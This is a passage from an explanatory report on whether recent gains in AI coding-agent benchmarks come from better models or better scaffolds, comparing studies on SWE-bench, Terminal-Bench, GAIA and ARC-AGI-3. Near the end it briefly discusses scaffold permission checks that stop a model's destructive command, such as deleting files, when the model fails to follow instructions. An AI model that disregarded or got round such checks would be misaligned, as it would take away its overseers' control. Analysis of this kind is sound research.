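| Opus 4.7 | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 57.3% |
| Opus 5 | – | 63.2% |

The score in Claude Code rose by 30 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, while switching from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code added only three or four points for the two models tested in both. Anthropic may have improved Claude Code between these tests, and the leaderboard lists a very high reasoning setting for the last two models but not for the first two. The questions are now public, so they could also have been in the newest models' training data.

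Scores in mini-SWE-agent rose even more for Google's models, from 8.2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer model had a limit of 500 steps instead of 250, but the extra steps probably can't account for a score nearly six times as high.

### Models that have practiced in a loop

A fixed scaffold may also favor models trained in a similar one. The project page for *mini-swe-agent* recommends it to researchers who want to "benchmark, fine-tune or RL", so some developers may have trained their models in the same scaffold later used to test them. GPT-4o came out before most developers trained models heavily in agent loops.

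Some of the gains in plain scaffolds could come from familiarity with a bare command line. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5 scored 25% higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a plain command-line scaffold, but for GPT-5.4 the gap was only 4%. If the command line kept GPT-5 from showing its full ability, comparing the two models in Terminus-2 exaggerates how much better GPT-5.4 is at programming.

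Comparing later models with GPT-4o's score in Agentless avoids part of this problem, since Agentless doesn't require models to run a loop. Within Agentless, o1 beat GPT-4o by 9 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it by 12, so at least some of the progress didn't come from learning to use a loop. But those models date from 2024, and the much larger gains since then came while developers were training models as agents.

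Whether that training taught programming or taught models how to work in a loop matters less for the original question. Either way, the change is in the weights, and a programmer could have written the scaffold that benefits from it for GPT-4 in an afternoon. The objection does limit what the scores show about newer models, because a model that has learned to fix Python bugs from a command line may be much less capable at other software work, as Shibaev and colleagues' tests suggested.

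## Why statistical studies credit the model or the scaffold so differently

Researchers have also compared how much models and scaffolds affect results across whole leaderboards, and their findings seem to conflict. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues concluded in their 2026 post *Just a Wrapper?* that scaffolds explain more of the variation in results than models do. In November 2026, Bulut attributed 81% to 91% of the differences in agents' ability to the model, using data in which the same models ran in several scaffolds.

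The studies contradict each other largely because they compared different things. Most of them divide up the variance in agents' scores, which measures how spread out the scores are (the average squared distance from the mean). If agents with the same model tend to score alike and agents with different models don't, the model explains a large share of the variance. That share depends on which agents are in the sample.

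### Bulut's model

Bulut's statistical model has this formula:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability + pair effect − task difficulty

Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5, its scaffold adds 0.5, and the two are a slightly poor match, which gives a pair effect of −0.2. On a task of difficulty 1, the log-odds of success are 0.8, or a 69% chance. On a task of difficulty 3, the chance is 23%.

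Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so Bulut estimated them from tens of thousands of recorded successes and failures. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, had introduced a similar model without the pair effect. The variance *V* of each part of ability then gives its share. For the model, this is:

model's share = *V*<sub>model</sub> / (*V*<sub>model</sub> + *V*<sub>scaffold</sub> + *V*<sub>pair</sub>)

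The formula leaves out task difficulty, so the shares describe only how agents differ from each other. The table gives Bulut's results, with margins of uncertainty in parentheses where the study calculated them.

| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed subset | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
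| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed subset | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The pair effect includes any real fit between a model and a scaffold, but also luck and anything the leaderboard's labels don't record, such as a new version of the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) points to three SWE-bench Verified entries that all paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold from the software company EPAM, but solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Bad data can also inflate the pair effect. Bulut dropped two runs with broken result files; keeping them would have made the effect's variance more than five times as large.

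### Why the SWE-bench splits differ

Of the 111 models in Bulut's full SWE-bench data, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one model. Suppose a company enters its own model in its own scaffold, solves 70% of the tasks, and neither appears in any other entry. A great model in a mediocre scaffold would explain the score as well as the reverse. For entries like this, the 53/38/9 split mostly reflects the method's starting assumptions about how abilities vary.

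The problem was made worse because the teams behind 34 runs hadn't disclosed their model, so Bulut had to count each of those runs as using a separate model. Using only the runs with a single named model gives a split of 68/24/7.

To get a cleaner answer, Bulut removed runs until every remaining model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every remaining scaffold appeared with at least two models. This left 35 runs, covering 10 models and 10 scaffolds. In this subset, the model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%. With so few runs, the scaffold's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

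It would be easy to conclude that scaffolds turned out to matter less once Bulut untangled them from models. But the estimated variance for scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the variance for models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share in the crossed subset would have been:

0.85 / (1.66 + 0.85 + 0.31) = 30%

Most of the drop from 38% to 14% comes from larger estimated differences between models, and only a little from smaller differences between scaffolds.

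The Terminal-Bench result is more reliable, because 29 of its 55 models ran in more than one scaffold and most runs made five attempts at each task. Bulut estimated each model's ability without the runs in Terminus 2, the scaffold the benchmark's creators use for comparison, then compared the estimates with how 25 of the models did in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95. This is good evidence that most of a model's ability carries over from one scaffold to another, which a strict version of the joint view would not predict.

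### Accuracy at a given price

Gundlach and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The project tests agents on tasks such as fixing bugs, browsing the web, handling airline customers and reproducing scientific results, and reports the cost of each test. On most benchmarks, it runs models in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark.

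Gundlach and colleagues first predicted each agent's score, in log-odds, from its cost and the benchmark it was tested on, which together explained about 52% of the variance. They then added either the identity of the model or the identity of the scaffold, and found that adding the scaffold improved the prediction more. They call the work a first pass, and had Claude Opus carry out the data analysis under their direction.

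Controlling for price changes the question. Suppose one model solves 60% of the tasks for $1 each and a better one solves 80% for $10 each. If a tenfold increase in cost usually comes with a 20-point gain, the calculation attributes the better model's whole advantage to price and none to the model. A scaffold that reaches the same score with far fewer tokens, on the other hand, gets full credit for the saving. (The adjustment also works against scaffolds that do well only by spending more.)

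In the most extreme cases, moving from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialized one cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 100, which Gundlach and colleagues compare to roughly two years of falling prices for AI models. Savings like these matter a lot to someone paying for an agent, but they aren't evidence that a better scaffold would have let GPT-4 fix bugs it couldn't fix however much was spent.

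The method also gives scaffolds more freedom than models to fit the data. Each model gets one number for all the benchmarks, even if it is good at programming and bad at browsing the web. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their numbers can reflect how well they worked there. This probably raises the scaffold's share, though nobody has measured by how much.

### A weak baseline and the 34-point gaps

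Gundlach and colleagues measured most scaffolds against HAL Generalist, the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They acknowledge that their results depend on this choice and that almost any scaffold would look impressive next to one without tools.

HAL Generalist did very badly at fixing bugs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the leaderboard's results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL Generalist. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, also a gap of 34 points. The gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

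A gap of 34 points is 17 of the 50 tasks, far more than luck would normally produce. But the gap seems specific to HAL Generalist rather than typical of simple scaffolds. When Vals AI ran GPT-5 on the full SWE-bench Verified, the model scored almost the same in SWE-agent as in mini-SWE-agent. If mini-SWE-agent had been the baseline, GPT-5's gap would probably have almost disappeared, and the scaffold would have explained much less of the variance.

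*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed results from the same leaderboard task by task, without controlling for price. Across the nine benchmarks, it found it about equally likely that models varied more than scaffolds or the reverse. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that scaffolds matter more therefore seems to depend on how they set up their comparison.

Hardy and colleagues found signs that scaffolds change *which* tasks an agent solves, even when the total stays similar. They estimated an 84% probability that this variation was larger between scaffolds than between models. But the leaderboard provides little evidence about software development in particular, because only two of the 24 models in their SWE-bench Verified Mini data had run in both scaffolds.

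The leaderboard also offers some support for the joint view. On GAIA, a benchmark of general research and office tasks, Gundlach and colleagues found that moving to a specialized scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had about a 58% chance of staying in the same order, little better than a coin toss. But on a benchmark of scientific programming, the specialized scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate.

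### Ranges and variances

Liu and colleagues started from the same SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as Bulut, but in their results models and scaffolds look almost equally important. They took 20 combinations of 7 models and 10 scaffolds and estimated how many percentage points each model and scaffold added to the score. The gap between the best and worst was 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 points for models.

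These are ranges, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading them as shares of variance. A range depends only on the two most extreme cases, so one terrible scaffold can make it much larger. Variance takes every case into account, and it squares the differences, which favors whichever factor has the larger ones. If models and scaffolds were spread out in the same way between their extremes, we could convert the ranges into a rough share for the scaffold:

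37.6² / (37.6² + 47.9²) = 38%

That is well above Bulut's estimate of 14% for the crossed subset but just within its upper limit of 39%, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to.

The same thing happens on Claw-SWE-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues ran three models in seven scaffolds. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites an earlier version of their results, in which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. The two figures are close, but in the more recent scores the model accounts for about 77% of the variance, the scaffold for 18%, and the particular pairing of the two for 5%, which is close to Bulut's split.

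Liu and colleagues also tested whether the better of two scaffolds depended on the model. They found statistically significant differences in six of nine comparisons, and the order sometimes reversed. For example, EPAM's scaffold beat Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o. This reversal is evidence for the joint view. However, the score for EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the average of the three entries, which ranged from 198 to 314 solved tasks, so changes to the scaffold between entries could explain part of the reversal.

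Reversals between models were rarer. In the 15 cases Bulut found where two models had both run in the same two scaffolds, the better model changed only twice, both times by a small margin. On this leaderboard, a developer could therefore choose a model mostly without considering the scaffold, but had to know the model before choosing a scaffold.

### When the model explains less than 3%

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of scaffolds by running three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of its corrected version of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Every model ran in every scaffold, so the results don't have the gaps found in the leaderboard data.

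| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

One study found that the task explained 32% of the variance, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3%, and the combination of model and scaffold 0.4%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation from one attempt to the next.

Dan and colleagues' 2.7% share for the model and Bulut's 81% are percentages of different totals. Dan and colleagues divided up the variance in individual successes and failures. About 94% of attempts succeeded, so knowing which model made an attempt does little to predict the outcome. Bulut divided up only the differences between agents, which leaves out the effects of task difficulty and luck.

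If we again leave out the task and the unexplained part, the model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variation, the scaffold for 9% and their pairing for 11%. That is close to Bulut's result, but the two aren't exactly comparable because Dan and colleagues didn't measure variance in log-odds. The experiment had only three models and one counted attempt per task, and a lot of the variation comes from Inkling, which did worse than the others and especially badly in Pi.

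As in other comparisons of current scaffolds, token use varied more than accuracy for some models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3's token use was about the same in all three scaffolds.

### The call to disclose scaffolds

In May 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued that nobody should compare models by their agent scores unless the developers disclose the scaffold. They proposed that every benchmark entry include a "harness card" with details such as the scaffold's tools, time limits, retry rules and how it manages the context window. They also argued that the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does, at least on long tasks and among models of similar ability.

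They tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the prompt and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one shortened the history, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full one also checked the agent's work at each step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

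| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. As shares, this is about 88% for the scaffold, 3% for the model and 9% for the particular pairing of the two, almost the reverse of Bulut's split.

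Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models with nearly identical scores on a coding leaderboard and three scaffolds that were deliberately different, so the scaffold was almost certain to matter more in their results. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds in general. But these choices make the experiment a poor guide to what changed between 2023 and 2026, when models were far from equal.

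Adding a hypothetical fourth model shows how much the choice of models matters. Suppose an older model scores 35 points below Kimi K2.6 in every scaffold, at 17%, 24% and 25.5%. These scores are plausible, since GPT-4o scored 23% on the full SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent. The older model therefore gains exactly as much from the better scaffolds as Kimi K2.6 does.

| Models in the sample | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
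|---|---|---|---|
| The three real models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| The same three and the invented older model | 93% | 6% | 1% |

The scaffold's share falls from 88% to 6%, although the scaffolds work just as well as before. Adding a very bad scaffold would raise the scaffold's share, as HAL Generalist probably did in the study by Gundlach and colleagues.

The scaffolds in this experiment may also not have been typical. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% in the full scaffold, while Vals AI got 69.0% from the older GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent, which has none of the full scaffold's checks. The experiment used only a sample of the benchmark's tasks, but the sample had about the same mix of difficulty as the whole benchmark. The experiment stopped agents after 50 steps, while SWE-bench's standard settings for mini-SWE-agent allow 250. The lower limit may have held all three models back, and some of the gain from the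 better scaffolds may have come from using the limited steps more efficiently.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on which factor matters more. Liu and colleagues could identify a single model for only 61 of the 134 entries they studied, so more than half of the leaderboard couldn't be used to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. They and Bulut both ask leaderboards to record the model, scaffold version and number of attempts in a standard form.

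### Why no share measures progress since 2023

All of these shares depend on the sample, and so do estimates of how well a model and a scaffold suit each other. Yao and colleagues estimated that GLM-5.3-Flash did 4.6 points better in the Goose scaffold than the averages for that model and scaffold would predict. When they removed a different model, Qwen3.8, from the data, the figure fell to 1.9 points. Qwen3.8 had done so badly in Goose that it lowered the scaffold's average and made the other models look unusually well suited to Goose.

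A scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing the work for them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from outside software development. Its benchmark asks agents to collect trade records from an unreliable source. The original scaffold handled retries and removed duplicates automatically. With it, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and graded the records for accuracy, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. The model's share of the variance could therefore be almost nothing or very large, depending on the scaffold and the grading.

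Results also depend on when the sample was taken. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), published by Epoch AI in June 2025, concluded that scores reflected the scaffold as much as the model. It cited DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own tests with Agentless. Some models at the time often couldn't call Epoch AI's tools. A sample with many such models will show large scaffold effects that may not appear in one taken a year later.

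Even a perfect sample of current agents could not show the effect of a feature they all share. For example, every agent that does Terminal-Bench tasks has some way to run commands. This explains none of the differences between their scores, but without it they would all score close to zero. Similarly, the agent loop could have been essential to progress since 2023 and still account for 0% of the variance in scores today.

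The reverse can happen with models. If a leaderboard keeps its old entries, the gap between GPT-4 and its successors counts toward the model's share. But if teams ran their newer models in newer scaffolds, some of that gap may be due to the scaffolds. For this sort of reason, Liu and colleagues and Bulut both warn that their estimates aren't causal. Teams choose the model and the scaffold together, and a skilled team may do a better job of both.

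None of the datasets has many combinations of models and scaffolds from before coding agents were in wide use. Bulut's Terminal-Bench runs date from October 2025 to May 2026, when agents were already widely used. The SWE-bench entries go back to October 2023, but few of the models and scaffolds were tested in multiple combinations. Gundlach and colleagues say their data can't be used to measure how scaffolds have improved over time.

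Liu and colleagues suggest a controlled experiment that runs the same models in the same scaffolds. To explain progress since 2023, the experiment would have to include models and scaffolds from each year, with old models run in new scaffolds and new models in old ones. Researchers could then measure how much each change added on its own. If most of the gain appeared only when both were new, as in the invented two-by-two example, there would still be no single correct way to divide it between model and scaffold.

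## Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

The relative importance of models and scaffolds may also change as models improve. People who see model capability as the bottleneck expect scaffolds to help less and less, and Noam Brown goes further in claiming that scale would make scaffolds unnecessary. People who see tooling as the bottleneck expect each new model to make new scaffolds worth building.

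Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who want developers to disclose their scaffolds, argue that no model upgrade can make up for missing feedback. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't respond to a failed test that the scaffold never shows it. This is a good argument for a basic agent loop but a weaker one for elaborate scaffolds, because the model must also be able to use the feedback. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, often failed to correct errors in its edits after SWE-agent showed them to it.

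### What Anthropic removed

An engineer at Anthropic built a scaffold for writing whole applications over several hours and described which parts became unnecessary with newer models. An early version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as its context window filled. The scaffold therefore periodically cleared the window and started a new agent with notes from the old one. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineer dropped the resets and had the scaffold summarize the conversation instead.

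The next version had three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator clicked through the running application after each sprint and rejected work that fell below a set standard. When the engineer asked for a retro video game maker, Opus 4.5 on its own produced one whose characters didn't respond to the controls. With the full scaffold it produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost.

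After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the work only near the end. The generator then worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built something less ambitious without it. The evaluator still caught serious omissions, such as a record button that didn't record. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks the model can't reliably do alone, and that Opus 4.6 could reliably do more alone than earlier models. In the engineer's view, the range of useful scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves to harder tasks.

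This is one person's judgment of a handful of runs, without benchmark scores. Still, the engineer's first attempt at simplifying, which cut many parts at once, made the results worse, so some of those parts were evidently helping.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, it replaced an instruction to write no code comments by default with one to match the surrounding code. Anthropic also found that giving newer models examples of how to use a tool made them explore fewer options.

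Anthropic moved some of that text, the instructions for testing and code review, into separate files that Claude opens when it needs them, and deleted instructions that also appeared in the descriptions of tools. While the prompt shrank, Claude Code gained tools, including automatic memory. Anthropic doesn't report how older models do with the short prompt, so we can't tell how much of the deleted text was ever necessary.

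### A prediction that failed on harder questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether scaffolds matter less for better models. Before collecting data, Starace registered a prediction that the gap between the best and worst scaffold would be smaller for three leading models than for two weaker ones. The test used 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general research and office tasks, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting.

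| Model | Gap on easier questions (points) | Gap on harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% with its worst scaffold and 84% with its best. Opus 4.7 also gained more than most of the other models in log-odds, so the result wasn't an artifact of measuring in percentage points. But the choice of scaffold barely affected GPT-5.5, another leading model.

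The 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The ReAct loop also had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two had identical tools but organized the work differently, and Opus 4.7 gained about the same from each. Much of the gap may therefore have come from better access to the web.

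Starace also switched off reasoning for every model to save money. A scaffold that makes the model plan probably helps more when reasoning is off, so the gaps may be smaller in normal use.

### Bug fixes and whole programs

Software tasks show a similar split. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a much more complex scaffold. When the task was to fix a reported issue, OpenCode's added complexity helped stronger models less than weaker ones. They saw the same trend on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where another scaffold, OpenHands, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with a stronger model.

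The trend reversed on more open-ended work, such as rebuilding a whole program, where only the stronger models could reliably use the complex scaffold. Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent to see which helped with rebuilding programs. Tools for reading and editing files gave fairly consistent gains, as did helper agents designed for the task, including one for testing the new program's behavior. General-purpose helper agents and shortening the history sometimes lowered the score. All the parts together added 7.4 points to Qwen3.7-Max's score and 6.2 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

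These models also ran without extended reasoning. Hu and colleagues cut the benchmark's step limit from 1,000 to 300, which may have favored scaffolds that get more done in each step.

Both trends make sense if a scaffold helps most when a task is somewhat too hard for the model alone. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) measured how much different models gained from scaffolds that other models had improved. On software tasks, Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, the stronger Qwen3-235B gained 19.3, and Opus 4.6 gained only 2.6. Weak models often didn't follow the scaffold's instructions, while Opus 4.6 could already solve many of the tasks. With harder tasks, the largest gain would probably go to a stronger model.

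### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. It provides a clear example of a scaffold holding back a strong model, though it doesn't test coding. Scores depend on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official scaffold. That scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model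 produced about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in the result, since its new score beat the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Opus 5. But François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, accepted the settings as fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to scaffolds built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that every customer can use.

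Scaffolding still made a large difference with a much better model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% with retained reasoning and compaction. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Models had also improved a lot, since GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was only 7.8%.

These results are strong evidence that better models still need memory, but weaker evidence that people have to keep inventing new scaffolds, because the official scaffold had removed something the models normally have. OpenAI already used both settings in Codex and had trained its models to work with them.

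### One changed instruction

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed a single instruction in an agent built on Codex. The original instruction told the model to keep working until it had finished, and Rodionov replaced it with one to stop and report back whenever it ran into a problem or wasn't sure how to proceed. Nobody read the reports, and a simple script replied with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary.

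The table shows scores on ARC-AGI-3's public games. The last column gives the scores with a scaffold designed for those games, which organized the model's observations by level and required the model to keep a written account of how each game worked.

| Model and reasoning setting | Original instruction | Stop and report | Game-specific scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 53.2% |
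| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 97.9% |

The new instruction helped in all four cases, but it increased token costs by 2 to 52%. The improvement could come from the extra computation, rereading the description, or both. On Terminal-Bench, which is closer to software work, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3, with no clear direction.

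The game-specific scaffold's advantage in points fell from 25.6 in the first row to 8.3 in the last, but the strongest setup had much less room to improve. The scaffold removed about 35% of the shortfall from a perfect score in the first row and 79% in the last, so by that measure its advantage grew.

Part of that advantage came from the simple rule of restarting a level after losing. The task description included this rule, but even GPT-5.6 Sol didn't always make the best use of it. When Rodionov had a script restart levels instead, it closed between a third and three fifths of the gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialized scaffold.

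Rodionov's scores are also far above OpenAI's 38.3% for the same model on the public games. The general agent could write and run programs and save files, while the scaffold in OpenAI's test had no such tools. The setups differed in other ways, including how they presented the games, but these tools probably explain a lot of the difference. Giving a strong model general tools seems to have helped far more than changing its instructions.

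### Scaffolds that models write

Progress in models could make scaffolds more useful if stronger models can build better scaffolds. In automated scaffold search, a model with fixed weights edits the program around it, tests the new version on a benchmark and uses the results to guide further changes.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent that had a command line and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. Their system then repeated these steps 80 times:

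1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A model reads the logs of that agent's attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents try another 140.
5. Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if its score fell, because a later version may build on it.

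The search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about two weeks and raised the score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%. A separate search with o3-mini raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system added a way to view selected lines and replace short passages, much like the tools people had designed for SWE-agent. It also learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one.

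Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the first and the best SWE-bench agents with other models on 200 tasks to see whether the improvements helped only one model.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Best scaffold found |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

At first sight, this is excellent evidence for the tooling view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold, and then tripled its score in a scaffold that nobody had designed for it. But it had scored 58.2% on the full benchmark in SWE-agent, so two weeks of searching produced a scaffold about as good as one that already existed. The 40-point gain mostly reflects how poor the starting scaffold was. The model also still mattered a great deal, since o3-mini reached only 33% in the same improved scaffold. (The search had used a Claude model, which may have given Claude 3.7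 Sonnet an advantage.)

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) started from good scaffolds in *Meta-Harness* and found much smaller gains. They had Claude Code search for better ones, choosing what to read from the code, scores and full logs of all earlier attempts before writing each new scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search raised Opus 4.6's score from 74.7% with the best starting scaffold to 76.4%, and the weaker Haiku 4.5's from 33.7% to 37.6%. The gain for Opus is only one or two tasks out of 89, and Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same tasks. They tested transfer to other models only in mathematics, where a scaffold raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had not been used in the search.

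The leaderboard scores they list give less support to the idea that scaffold gaps shrink as models get stronger. Among the three hand-built scaffolds listed with both models, the gap between the best and worst was 6.2 points for Haiku 4.5 and 16.7 for Opus 4.6, and it was also larger for Opus in log-odds. Different teams built these scaffolds, perhaps with stronger models in mind, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

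Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved a lot. A better model can therefore lead to a better scaffold, which makes it harder to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. A scaffold search might not have worked in 2023, because GPT-4 would have had to do the programming.

### Help with reasoning and access to a computer

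Compulsory plans, sprints, worked examples and reminders to check the work are parts of a scaffold that make up for weak reasoning. Other parts give the model access to files, run its commands, store what happened earlier and control what it is allowed to do, none of which a model can do by producing text alone. The evidence that scaffolding becomes unnecessary is mostly about the parts that help with reasoning.

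Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these parts separately in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and a Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. In one experiment, the scaffold kept a written plan and added it to every prompt. This helped weaker models keep going long enough to attempt a fix, so they solved more tasks. Stronger models solved about as many tasks with or without the plan, though it saved money by reducing unnecessary checks after an edit.

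This pattern fits what happened at Anthropic, where sprints and detailed rules became unnecessary but a planner still helped with very ambitious projects. It also suggests that the task lists in AutoGPT and BabyAGI were meant to supply a skill that developers later trained into models. But the change is gradual and depends on the task, as Rodionov's results with GPT-5.6 Sol show.

Models still need access to a computer, but the scaffold that provides it can be simpler for stronger models. Fan and colleagues found that special tools for reading, searching and editing files helped models that were bad at using a command line. Models that were good at it did well with the command line alone, at a much lower cost, though they still relied on a scaffold to run every command.

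Models with larger context windows need less scaffolding for memory, but they still need some. Fan and colleagues found that managing the history helped most when the window was small, mainly by preventing it from overflowing, which agrees with Lewis's experiment. Developers now also train models to work from summaries of their earlier work, but a program still has to store those summaries and send them back. One of Fan and colleagues' scaffolds let models retrieve old tool results that had been removed from the prompt, but models rarely used the option and it didn't improve their scores.

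Training may also be able to replace only part of a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) concludes that when a scaffold calls a model many times and keeps track of progress between calls, developers can't fully transfer the benefit into the weights of a model of the same size. In one experiment, training a model on records of a search algorithm solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, didn't improve its performance. A larger model might do better, and a coding agent can write and run a search program instead of imitating one.

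Permissions are different because they restrict the agent rather than make it more capable. McAteer expects models to absorb most of the scaffold, but not permissions, identity and trust, and argues that a model that absorbed its own permissions would no longer have any. Early versions of Claude Code included strongly worded instructions meant to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and Anthropic now leaves more of these decisions to the model's judgment. But if a model fails to follow an instruction not to delete a file, a permission check in the scaffold can still stop the command from running.

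## Large software projects and the limits set by people

Most benchmark tasks take a skilled person minutes or hours. On a project that takes weeks, someone has to divide the work into parts that fit together. Orchestration, the part of a scaffold that assigns and coordinates the work of many agents, should therefore matter most on these longer projects. The evidence comes mainly from companies describing their own projects, usually without a controlled comparison.

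### Cursor's browser

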